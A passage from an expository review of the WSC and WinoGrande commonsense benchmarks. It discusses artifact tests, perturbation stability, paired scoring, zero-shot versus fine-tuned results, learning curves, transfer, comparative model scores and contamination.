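| No candidates | doesn't fit into because it is too large. |
| Partial sentence | because it is too large. |

The reasoning is that nobody could answer such fragments properly, so a model that beats guessing must be using artifacts. The last column of the next table follows from the other two, assuming those columns cover the same sentences.

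| Test and version | Sentences right | Both twins right | Neither twin right |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC, no candidates | 60.72% | 40.35% | 19% |
| WSC, partial sentence | 64.88% | 33.88% | 4% |
| WinoGrande, no candidates | 53.07% | 31.05% | 25% |
| WinoGrande, partial sentence | 53.11% | 22.34% | 16% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The model clearly beat chance on the WSC, where Elazar and colleagues found many artifacts. They judged that WinoGrande has far fewer. Only its no-candidate score was more than six points above chance.

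Even those six points are weak evidence. Without the candidates, RoBERTa got both WinoGrande twins right in 31% of pairs and both wrong in 25%. Its group score was above the 25% expected by chance partly because it changed its answer between twins more often than random guessing would, and these changes were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. It scored 53% on single sentences, and guessing on 568 sentences would score between 46% and 54% in 95% of cases. With either deletion, RoBERTa therefore did little or no better than chance on WinoGrande.

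A group score of 25% on partial sentences, the level expected from guessing, does not show that a model is guessing. When Elazar and colleagues left out the 37 WSC sentences that Trichelair and colleagues had identified as associative, the group score on partial sentences fell to 25.00%, but the model still got 59.90% of the single sentences right, which is hard to do by luck. It often gave both twins the same answer, which lowered the group score, but when its answers differed they were usually right, so it helps to look at both scores.

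The result is the same with a different training loss. In an appendix, Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoBERTa's pretrained word predictor, which Liu and colleagues had found more reliable. The group scores on WinoGrande fell to 17.69% without the candidates and 14.18% with partial sentences, because the model gave both twins the same answer in about three quarters of the pairs or more. It got 54.87% and 54.43% of the single sentences right, slightly more than before. The lower group scores mostly reflect how the model reacts to broken sentences. They are not evidence that WinoGrande has fewer artifacts, although the researchers thought this model relied less on them.

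### What the fragments can miss

The case against the WSC is a little weaker than the scores suggest, because some fragments still make sense. A person who reads "doesn't fit into because it is too large" and has to choose between a trophy and a suitcase will probably say the trophy, since trophies go into suitcases. That answer comes from common sense rather than an artifact. Questions about two people don't have this problem, because names don't offer the same kind of clue. Elazar and colleagues expected people to fail on the fragments but report no test of this.

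RoBERTa may also have memorized some sentences from its pretraining data. It answered both trophy twins correctly in both cut-down versions, although Trichelair's annotators had not marked the pair as associative. Elazar and colleagues found this much-cited sentence on several websites, two of which appear in a web archive that RoBERTa's developers used for pretraining. But a program that guessed at random would pass all four tests on about 8 of the 136 pairs, so this one success is only weak evidence of memorization.

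The main worry for WinoGrande is artifacts that the deletions cannot reveal. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI with a code word in each of the two sentences. Neither word alone revealed the answer, but the two together always did. A model that saw only one sentence could only guess, while a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding them.

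The original SNLI also contains a real case. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. In one example, the second sentence was about a boy crying. With the word "camera" added, the model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

Neither deletion would expose the clue in the WinoGrande question about Justin and Robert. Removing the names hides which man has anxiety, and keeping only the last clause removes the word "anxiety".

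According to Feng and colleagues, the usual procedure is to train a new model on the shortened text. Sakaguchi and colleagues did this with their own shortened questions, and RoBERTa scored 50.0%. Elazar and colleagues instead took a model trained on complete questions and tested it on fragments, and the unfamiliar input may have lowered its accuracy. The two experiments have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it more likely that WinoGrande has few clues in the words near the blank.

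### Changes that should not matter

Deletion tests whether a model can answer when it should not be able to. The reverse test makes changes to a sentence that should not affect the answer and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, made seven kinds of change to the 285 WSC sentences. One of the original sentences is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him."

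| Change | Example | Sentences changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | Sid is explaining his theory | 281 |
| Number | Sid and Johnny explain it to Mark and Andrew | 253 |
| Gender | Lucy explains it to Emma | 155 |
| Voice | The theory was explained by Sid | 220 |
| Relative clause | a clause about where "we" had seen Sid | 283 |
| Adverb | Sid diligently explained | 283 |
| Synonym or name | John explains it to Jad | 285 |

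Three crowd workers answered each sentence, and the researchers took the majority answer, as in WinoGrande. They compared these answers with those of three models without fine-tuning and two fine-tuned models. One of the fine-tuned models was Sakaguchi and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained on the full training set. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured stability, the share of changed sentences that got the same answer as the original.

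| Who answered | Original sentences | Changed sentences, average | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.4% |
| XLNet, a similar model | 64.6% | 61.6% | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | 64.3% | 79.3% |
| BERT, fine-tuned by Kocijan's group | 72.3% | 70.0% | 85.1% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 88.4% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| People | 97.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

The changes lowered accuracy by a few points for both people and models, and by more for people than for most models. But the models without fine-tuning started not far above 50%, the score expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Stability, or how often an answer stays the same after a change, shows the difference better. These models gave a new answer to roughly one in five of the changed sentences, compared with one in 17 for people. But a system can be stable without being accurate, as a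 simple word-counting program in the same study was 96% stable and only 54% accurate.

People and models had trouble with different changes. RoBERTa without fine-tuning kept its answer for only 61% of the sentences with switched genders, and its accuracy there was 53.6%, although changing Sid and Mark to Lucy and Emma does not change the reasoning required. People did worst when the researchers inserted a relative clause, with 91.2% correct. Badly written sentences probably caused some of these errors. The paper's example begins "Sid, which we had seen", which is not good English. Three linguistics students reviewed the 25 relative-clause sentences that the crowd workers had missed. They called one ambiguous and solved only 13 of the other 24.

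Fine-tuning on WinoGrande removed most of the instability and made the model as stable as people, although its accuracy was still about seven points lower. It changed its answer most often on passive sentences (8.6%) and on those with relative clauses (7.8%). Abdou and colleagues found few examples of either in the WinoGrande training questions, of which only about 5% are in the passive and 6.5% contain a relative clause. They left open whether the added stability counts as better reasoning, because people cope with such changes without practicing on thousands of similar questions. Elazar and colleagues ran a zero-shot test to find out how much the training questions had contributed.

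### When a model ignores the special word

Abdou and colleagues also scored the WSC by pairs a year before Elazar and colleagues proposed the group score. The scores of models without fine-tuning fell much more than people's did when both twins had to be answered correctly. RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande came close to the human pattern.

To see why the other models failed, the researchers hid the special word from BERT, which makes the twins identical and leaves no basis for preferring either candidate. In sentences whose candidates can be swapped, BERT chose the one mentioned second 67% of the time in the original order and 70% after the swap, so its preference was for a position rather than a particular person or thing. In the passive versions, it usually chose the one mentioned first.

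BERT was often most confident about sentences in which it ignored the special word. In one pair, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her quickly because "she" always has good luck (Alice) or always wears a red turban (Jade). BERT strongly preferred Alice in both, which gave it one of its most confident right answers and one of its most confident wrong ones. BERT gets half the points for this pair when the sentences are scored separately, but none under the group score.

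### Later tests that use pairs

*EvoGrad* (Sun and Emami, 2024) started from seven WSC and seven WinoGrande sentences that every model tested had answered correctly. People and ChatGPT then changed a few words at a time, sometimes reversing the answer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 65.0% on the resulting questions, and people scored 92.8%. Gevers and colleagues also lowered scores on WinoGrande by moving the blank to the end.

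*Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the candidates in WSC questions with ones that suggest the wrong answer. In one original question, a man can't lift his son because "he" is too weak. In the new version, a bodybuilder can't lift a frail senior, so "weak" suggests the wrong person, though the reasoning is the same. After seeing one worked example, GPT-4 got 86.0% of pairs right on the WSC but 68.6% on the new questions. Part of this drop occurs because the researchers looked for candidates that made a smaller model fail.

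Paired scoring also changes results for much newer models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used everyday choices with an unstated requirement. If a car wash is 50 meters away, a person has to drive there to wash the car but can walk there to buy a gift card. A model that always answers "drive" gets every car-washing question right, so a test made up of only those questions would give it full marks. The researchers wrote 100 pairs and measured the difference between two rates:

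S = P(drive, when the car has to be there) − P(drive, when it does not)

The same formula applies to the other scenarios, with the appropriate action in place of driving. A model that ignores the requirement has an S of 0, and a perfect one has an S of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in every trial in which the requirement applied, the best result of the ten models. But it acted as if the requirement applied in 18% of the trials in which it did not, and ranked fourth when both kinds of trial counted. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 0.88, scored as high as the human raters, who had 0.87. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test.

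## Whether the ability came from pretraining or from the training questions

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande after pretraining and then training on about 40,000 similar questions, and the score alone doesn't show which of the two gave it the ability to answer. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models had learned mostly from the training questions, and that this is a poor way to give a model common sense. Their experiments support this conclusion less firmly than they thought.

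### The case for testing without training

Common sense includes a huge number of facts, such as that steel is hard and that planets are big, and a training set of any practical size can include only a small fraction of them. In one WSC sentence, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel. In a WinoGrande training question, someone buys a steel property and a wooden one, and the reader must say which was harder. A model could learn from the training question that steel is hard and use that fact to answer the WSC question, but it would learn nothing about other materials, such as styrofoam.

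Elazar and colleagues wanted training questions to teach a model only the format of the test, so that the test would measure the common sense the model had before fine-tuning. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, also avoided fine-tuning because it makes it hard to tell whether a model's knowledge came from pretraining or from the training questions.

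### Masking the special word

The obvious zero-shot test for a model like BERT, hiding the pronoun and comparing the probabilities of the two candidates, is unreliable because these models split some words into pieces. If "trophy" is one token and "suitcase" is two, the input has one gap for the trophy and two for the suitcase, and the number of gaps is a clue to the answer. Hiding one piece at a time doesn't help, because a visible "suit" makes "case" very likely.

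Elazar and colleagues put the correct answer in place of the pronoun, hid the special word, and compared the probabilities of the two possible special words.

| Text shown to the model | Choices | Right word |
|---|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___. | large, small | large |
| The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the brown suitcase is too ___. | large, small | small |

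They left out pairs that differ in more than one word or whose special word is more than one token. The largest models they tested were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a relative of BERT with fewer parameters (the weights that training adjusts). None were fine-tuned.

| Model | WinoGrande, sentences | WinoGrande, pairs | WSC, sentences | WSC, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 55.56% | 12.50% | 61.41% | 23.91% |
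| RoBERTa-large | 54.86% | 12.50% | 73.91% | 47.83% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 58.68% | 20.83% | 78.80% | 57.61% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

On WinoGrande, every model got fewer than 25% of pairs right, the rate expected from guessing, and the researchers described the models' performance as random. They gave the better WSC results less weight because they had found many artifacts in that test. But ALBERT got 54.79% of WSC pairs right without the associative sentences, so the obvious word associations explain little of its success.

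AFLite may also explain the gap between the tests. It probably deleted the questions on which RoBERTa's pretraining helped most, so a zero-shot score on the remaining questions understates what RoBERTa learned in pretraining.

The researchers also checked whether the masked format was harder than the original. RoBERTa got 64.97% of pairs right after training on questions in the masked format, and 55.93% after training on the same questions in the original format. They concluded that the masked format was, if anything, easier. This result applies to a model trained on thousands of examples in that format, and it gives little evidence of how well a model would handle the format without that training.

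### Why the pair scores fell below guessing

Both sentences in a twin pair offer the same two words. If a model always assigns a higher probability to "large" than to "small" after "is too", perhaps because "large" is more common there, it will be right about the trophy and wrong about the suitcase. A model with a similar preference on every pair would get 50% of the sentences right but never both in a pair.

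The model's preference in a given text x can be written as

d(x) = log P(large | x) − log P(small | x)

The model gets both twins right only if d is positive for the trophy and negative for the suitcase. If d is 2.5 for the trophy and 1.5 for the suitcase, the model has shifted toward "small" for the suitcase, as it should, but not enough to overcome its general preference for "large". It earns no credit for the pair.

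This seems to have happened on WinoGrande. The paper reports 354 sentences for this test, but the published percentages fit 288, or 144 pairs. The results below use that count.

| Model | Both twins right | Same word for both twins | Both twins wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 18 pairs | 122 pairs | 4 pairs |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 30 pairs | 109 pairs | 5 pairs |

A program that guesses gets both twins right about as often as it gets both wrong, even if it favors one word. Guessing would produce a split as uneven as ALBERT's 30 to 5 less than once in 50,000 tries, so ALBERT was not guessing. It chose the same word for both twins in three quarters of the pairs, but when it chose different words it was usually right. Pretraining had given it some relevant knowledge, though the evidence for this comes from only a small share of the pairs.

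### How scores grew with the number of training questions

WinoGrande comes with training sets of five sizes, which let researchers plot a learning curve. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that RoBERTa did no better than chance after training on 160 questions, then improved steadily with more. In *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020) plotted the same kind of curve for a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model that handles every task by generating text.

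| Training questions | RoBERTa, test questions | T5, test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% | 68.3% |
| 640 | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% | 77.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% | 82.4% |
| 40,938 | 79.1% | 84.6% |

Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that the best models of 2019 would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. They do not explain the calculation, but they may have used something like a straight line through RoBERTa's last two scores, which reaches the human score of 94% at about 145,000 questions. A straight line underestimates the number needed, because RoBERTa's learning curve was flattening. The last fourfold increase in questions added only 4.4 points. If every further fourfold increase had added as much, RoBERTa would have needed more than four million questions. T5 scored 5.5 points higher than RoBERTa with no extra questions.

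In 2021, Elazar and colleagues plotted new learning curves. They re-split the training set, trained each model on up to 16,000 questions and scored it by pairs. Each figure below is an average of three runs, except those in the first row, which come from models not trained on any of these questions.

| Training questions | RoBERTa, sentences | RoBERTa, pairs | ALBERT, sentences | ALBERT, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
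| 0 | 56.4% | 16.6% | 55.6% | 17.2% |
| 500 | 49.7% | 14.2% | 60.1% | 32.4% |
| 2,000 | 49.7% | 16.4% | 62.9% | 53.3% |
| 4,000 | 49.7% | 18.9% | 67.4% | 55.7% |
| 8,000 | 50.4% | 39.3% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| 16,000 | 60.4% | 53.1% | 76.8% | 64.2% |

They took these curves to show that the models had acquired no commonsense reasoning in pretraining and then improved very slowly. The exception was ALBERT's early jump, which they acknowledged might have another cause.

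RoBERTa's flat start is probably due largely to the training procedure. The model had done much better with 2,558 questions in 2019, when Sakaguchi and colleagues searched for good settings and reported their best run. Elazar and colleagues used the same settings throughout and averaged their runs, so any run that failed to learn the task, as some of Yordanov's did, pulled the average toward 50%.

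The pair scores in these curves are also easy to misread. With 8,000 questions, RoBERTa got 39% of pairs right while scoring 50% on sentences. If both figures cover the same questions, it also got both sentences wrong in about 39% of pairs. It had learned that changing the special word changes the answer, but not which answer goes with which word. A program that applies only this rule and otherwise guesses gets half of the pairs right.

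ALBERT's rise from 17% to 53% of pairs within 2,000 questions is therefore less impressive than it looks. Its sentence score rose by only seven points, and it got both twins wrong in about 28% of pairs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the pretrained word predictor, ALBERT got 61.4% of sentences right after 2,000 questions, about the same as before, but only 34.5% of pairs, so much of the early jump came from learning that twins have opposite answers.

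### Whether training supplies knowledge or unlocks it

One would still expect a model to learn the format quickly if it already has useful knowledge and needs practice in applying it. Elazar and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. Common sense may consist of knowledge, such as the hardness of steel, and reasoning, such as comparing two objects. Pretraining could supply some of the knowledge, and a few thousand questions could teach the reasoning.

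Their own premise also suggests that the ability came from pretraining. If 40,000 questions cannot contain the facts that a test of common sense requires, a model that answers four out of five new questions after training on them must have learned most of the facts elsewhere, unless it relied on artifacts. Their deletion tests had found few artifacts in WinoGrande. RoBERTa's 14-point lead over BERT also favors pretraining, which was the main difference between the two models.

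In an earlier paper, *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) warned against reading too much into zero-shot failures. They tested models on simple reasoning tasks, such as filling in "younger" or "older" in a sentence that compares two ages. Without training on the task, RoBERTa got 98% of these right and BERT got 50%. They argued that a success like RoBERTa's shows that a model has the skill, but a failure may only mean that the wording did not suit it. They tried several wordings and kept the one that worked best. They also trained models on small numbers of examples, assuming that a model that learns quickly probably already had most of what it needed. To check this, they compared the models' learning curves with those of networks without language pretraining. Neither WinoGrande learning curve has such a comparison.

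T5's score depended heavily on how it was tested. Lin and colleagues took a T5 that had not been trained on WinoGrande and had it judge each completed sentence by producing one of two words. It scored 50.6% on the development questions when they counted the words it produced, and 60.8% when they compared the probabilities it gave those words. After training on 160 questions, T5 reached 68.3% on the test, and in *UnifiedQA* (2020) another T5 run reached 75.6%. So few questions cannot teach a model much about the world. But Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues point out in *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) that T5's developers mixed the SuperGLUE tasks into its pretraining. SuperGLUE includes a version of the WSC, so T5 had been trained on similar questions before it was given any from WinoGrande.

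Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's DeepMind, is better evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues tested it without any fine-tuning and scored each candidate by the probability of the text from the blank onward, much as Trinh and Le had. It got 71.1% of the WinoGrande development questions right. When it saw only the part of the sentence from the blank onward, it got 50.8%, so clues in that part alone do not explain the result. GPT-3 had also scored well above guessing without fine-tuning. Smaller versions of Gopher did worse, and one with 400 million parameters, about RoBERTa's size, scored 52.2%. The Gopher results show that pretraining can supply what WinoGrande requires, but not that RoBERTa's pretraining did.

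In *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* (2021), language models learned to state everyday facts from up to 10,000 times fewer examples than the full training collection, and performed nearly as well as models trained on all of it. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to express knowledge it gained in pretraining. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn examples containing new facts much more slowly than examples that fit what they already know. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found the same for medical terms and their code numbers. On terms it already linked weakly to the right code, a model stopped improving after ten passes through the data, but it was still learning the others after twenty. The last two studies tested isolated facts and newer models, so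 their findings apply only loosely to RoBERTa and Winograd-style questions.

Odd wording may also have lowered the zero-shot scores. Elazar and colleagues noticed that the phrase "steel property" is less natural English than most of the WSC. They suggested that fine-tuning might partly get a model used to WinoGrande's style, but did not test this. Gevers and colleagues rewrote questions to put the blank at the end, which was supposed to make the task more natural for models that read from left to right, but the largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 78% to 70%. This result doesn't settle whether wording matters, because they also changed the scoring from the probability of the words after the candidate to the probability of the candidate itself, and either change could have caused the drop.

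### Transfer to other tests

If a model learns something general from WinoGrande's questions, it should do better on other tests. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tried it on several, including KnowRef, a set of pronoun questions taken from web text. The test least like WinoGrande was COPA, in which a model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. For example, it must choose whether a man broke his toe because he got a hole in his sock or because he dropped a hammer on his foot.

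| Test | RoBERTa without WinoGrande | Trained on WinoGrande only | Trained on WinoGrande, then on the test's own training data | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 83.1% (trained on DPR) | 90.1% | | 96.5% |
| Pronoun questions from the 2016 competition | 86.3% (trained on DPR) | 87.5% | | 92.5% |
| KnowRef | 84.2% (trained on DPR) | 85.6% | | 92.0% |
| DPR | 91.7% (trained on DPR) | 92.5% | 93.1% | 95.2% |
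| COPA | 86.4% (trained on COPA) | 84.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |

The gain is about 19 sentences on the WSC and one question out of 80 on the competition questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues were most struck by the result on COPA, because COPA's questions look so unlike WinoGrande's, and they suggested that WinoGrande could serve as a source of commonsense knowledge for other tasks.

The WinoGrande paper also gives a less flattering explanation for the improvement. The older tests might contain so many artifacts that training on WinoGrande only made RoBERTa better at exploiting them, in which case all the scores overstate machines' common sense. The paper does not determine how much of the improvement each explanation accounts for.

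COPA does contain artifacts. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), RoBERTa scored 59.6% when it saw only the two possible answers, without the event they were supposed to explain. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022), it scored 78% when it also saw the event but the words of each answer were in random order. Similarly, in *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), Ruan, Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most on the WSC sentences that word association can solve.

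Artifacts do not explain most of RoBERTa's success on COPA, though. After ordinary training on COPA, it still got 85.3% of the harder questions right, those that the version without the event did not answer correctly every time. The size of the gain from WinoGrande is uncertain. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured a gain of 4.2 points over their own baseline, but noted that they could not reproduce RoBERTa's published COPA score of 90.6%, which is the same as their result with WinoGrande. RoBERTa scored 87.7% in the 2019 COPA study's replication, which would put the gain at about three points.

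Lourie and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, using a smaller version of T5. Training it on five other commonsense tests before WinoGrande raised its score on the development questions from 77.0% to 78.7%. They also added two large databases of everyday facts to its training, separately and together, and it scored between 76.3% and 78.2%. If the models had mainly lacked facts, the databases should have helped more. Practice on questions helped slightly, which fits the idea that training mostly teaches a model how to use the knowledge it already has. Lourie's group also suggested a simpler reason the databases did not help more, which is that they were not in the form of questions, so the model may have been unable to carry the facts over.

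## How later and larger models score

Larger models raised WinoGrande scores much more than extra practice questions or databases of facts did. RoBERTa scored 79.1% in 2019, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7% in 2025, slightly above the crowd workers' 94.0%. Some of the differences between models come from changes in how researchers ran the test during those years, including how many questions a model practiced on, which questions they scored and how they determined its answer.

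| Model | Year | WinoGrande questions the model saw first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2019 | full training set | 79.1% |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 2020 | full training set | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 2020 | full training set | 89.4% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | some in the prompt | 77.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2023 | none | 80.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | a few in the prompt | 87.5% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 2024 | not stated | 83.7% |
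| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | three in the prompt | 94.7% |

### Fine-tuned models

Lin and colleagues got T5 to 84.6% by turning each question into two inference problems. In one question, a man never visits the speaker's home, but the speaker always goes to his house because "the ____ is smaller". T5 received everything before the blank as a premise, with "home is smaller" or "house is smaller" as a hypothesis, and had to answer "entailment" or "contradiction" for each. The researchers chose the candidate for which "entailment" was more probable.

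Small changes in method moved T5's score by a point or two. On the development questions, it scored 84.0% when Lin and colleagues went by the words it produced and 85.4% when they compared probabilities. Replacing the two answer words with "true" and "false" raised the score to 86.5%. They had submitted the 85.4% version to the official leaderboard, where it scored 84.6% on the test questions. T5 had roughly eight times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and they conceded that size alone might explain its gain over that model.

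UnifiedQA, a larger T5 already trained on question sets in several formats, reached 89.4%. Lourie and colleagues then fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on five other commonsense tests before training it on WinoGrande. They called the result UNICORN and reported 86.6%, which looks worse than UnifiedQA's score.

It probably isn't one, because the leaderboard ranks models by their whole learning curve instead of their best score. If a₁ to a₅ are a model's accuracies after training on each of the five training sets, from 160 questions up to the full set, the ranking score is the area under the curve:

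A = (a₁/2 + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅/2) / 4

Each training set is about four times the size of the one before, so the formula spaces them evenly. T5's five test scores give an area of 76.7%, which matches the figure Lin and colleagues reported from the leaderboard. RoBERTa's scores give 66.4%. Lourie and colleagues note that WinoGrande uses a learning curve to evaluate models, so their 86.6% is almost certainly an area too. That puts UNICORN about ten points ahead of the smaller T5, rather than two. Accuracy generally rises with more training questions, so UNICORN must have scored above 86.6% with the full set, perhaps around 90%.

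### Models that only see a prompt

From GPT-3 onward, most developers stopped training on WinoGrande's questions before testing. They gave the model each question alone (zero-shot) or with a few solved examples (few-shot). GPT-3 scored 77.7% few-shot, close to what RoBERTa scored after training on 40,000 questions. Meta reported zero-shot scores for Llama 2 that rose from 69.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version to 80.2% for the largest. In 2023, OpenAI reported a few-shot score of 87.5% for GPT-4.

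Gevers and colleagues, who collected several of these figures, could not tell whether developers had scored their models on the development or the test questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues kept the test answers private, so most researchers report development scores. The two sets come from the same filtered collection and seem about equally hard, since RoBERTa scored 79.3% on one and 79.1% on the other. But development scores for fine-tuned models tend to be slightly high, because researchers use the same questions to choose which version of the model to keep. Lin and colleagues did this with T5, and its test score was 0.8 points lower than its development score.

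A model's score depends a lot on how researchers read off its answer. Google reported 83.7% for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a family of models it released in 2024 for anyone to download. For *MUBENCH*, a collection of tests in 61 languages, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared how probable the same model found each completed sentence, and it scored 76.6% in English. Gevers and colleagues compared only the probability of the words after the blank and got 66%.

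The last figure is a doubtful measure of the model, because the 9-billion-parameter version scored 74% in the same experiment. In the MuBench results the larger version is ahead, as expected, by 76.6% to 71.8%. Something in how Gevers and colleagues ran the 27-billion-parameter model probably lowered its score. Their result for the largest Llama 2, 78%, is much closer to Meta's 80.2%.

Small models do especially badly when they have to state an answer. Ojastu and colleagues gave a dozen models three solved examples and asked for an answer. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 55.5%, not far above guessing. The older and slightly smaller Llama 2 had scored 69% when Gevers and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to each version of the sentence. A small model may therefore assign the right sentence a higher probability and still give the wrong answer when asked.

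The Estonian group's results are the most useful record of how 2025 models performed, because every model was tested on the English test set with the same prompt format.

| Model | English test questions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 83.4% |
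| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 79.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 73.6% |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion parameters | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 55.5% |
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 51.9% |

Claude's lead over the crowd workers is about 12 questions out of 1,767. Its lead over the other models is much larger, but the models ran under different conditions. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of it, and left Claude in its default mode. GPT-5's 83.5% is lower than the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 two years earlier, which reflects the settings more than OpenAI's progress. Stronger models have come out since.

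The 89 test questions that the Estonian translators found faulty also lower the scores. Four of the larger open models averaged 56.5% on the faulty questions and 81.3% on the ordinary ones. Leaving out the faulty questions would raise the models' overall average from 80.3% to about 81.6%.

### The same questions with the blank at the end

Gevers and colleagues wanted to know whether scores like these would hold if the questions were reworded. In their collection, WinoWhat, they rewrote each development question so that the blank is the last word. For example, a sentence about the trophy being too big might instead end "because of the size of the ____". They reasoned that a model that understood the original should do just as well on the new version, since both contain the same information.

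Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, each proposed a rewrite of every question. The researchers picked the best rewrite of each question by hand and corrected 433 of these. Three members of the group then rated a sample of 100 for grammar and the position of the blank. All three accepted 85, and at least two accepted 97.

The researchers also sorted the questions by the type of knowledge needed to answer them: physical, social, numerical, temporal or spatial. A question could belong to more than one type. GPT-4o-mini wrote out the reasoning for each question, and GPT-4o used this to assign the types. One researcher independently labeled 100 questions and agreed with GPT-4o on 83% of the labels. They had planned a sixth type, causal knowledge, but dropped it because every question needed it.

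Each cell below gives the score on the original questions, then on the rewritten ones. Gevers and colleagues also tested OPT, an older family of models from Meta. Every model did worse on the rewritten questions.

| Model | All questions | Physical | Social | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 69% → 58% | 71% → 61% | 68% → 56% | 69% → 53% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 72% → 62% | 73% → 63% | 72% → 61% | 70% → 61% |
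| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78% → 70% | 77% → 73% | 79% → 68% | 79% → 69% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 68% → 59% | 71% → 60% | 68% → 57% | 63% → 62% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74% → 68% | 74% → 68% | 73% → 67% | 75% → 62% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 66% → 56% | 74% → 59% | 60% → 54% | 69% → 51% |

Scores fell by 6 to 11 points overall, and the average fall was similar for physical, social and numerical questions (9, 10 and 11 points). Every model could handle all three types to some degree, and the type with the best score varied from model to model. The fall on numerical questions varied most, from 1 point to 18, perhaps only because there are far fewer of them than physical or social ones.

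The group concluded that WinoGrande overestimates how well language models reason. The scores do show that a model's result depends on the form of the question, but the change of scoring that came with the new wording could have lowered the results by itself. For the original questions, the group used Trinh and Le's partial score, the probability of the words after the candidate. For the rewritten questions, where nothing follows the candidate c, the score was

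log P(c | text before the blank)

This formula chooses the answer by the candidate's own probability. If a model finds "suitcase" likelier than "trophy" in general, that preference favors "suitcase" whatever the sentence means. Candidates with several tokens are also at a disadvantage, because the model multiplies one probability for each token. The partial score largely avoids both problems because it takes the candidate as given. Gevers and colleagues also had a sensible reason for preferring the new score. The words after a blank may be likely or unlikely simply as a continuation, whereas a blank at the end makes the model choose using only the preceding text.

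Trinh and Le's models had also done better when the score left out the candidate's own probability. Scoring the whole completed sentence, in both the original and the rewritten form, would show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

Poor rewriting cannot account for the whole fall in scores. Even if a model could only guess on the 15% of rewrites that did not satisfy all three raters, the largest Llama 2 would lose about four points, half of its actual fall. The smallest would lose about three of the 11 points it actually lost.

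### Test questions in pretraining text

A model could also do worse on rewritten questions because it had memorized the originals. Pretraining text comes mostly from the web and can include test questions, which researchers call contamination. Gevers and colleagues cite searches that found 58.2% of the WSC's sentences in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text, and about 30% in another, The Pile.

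WinoGrande's questions are much rarer online. OpenAI found about 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 questions in GPT-4's pretraining text. Another search found 1.1% of the development questions on the web or in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, between December 2020 and October 2023.

These shares are too small to explain much. A model that had memorized the answers to 1.1% of the development questions (about 14) instead of guessing them would gain about seven right answers, or 0.6 points. The real gain is probably smaller, because a web page may contain a question without its answer.

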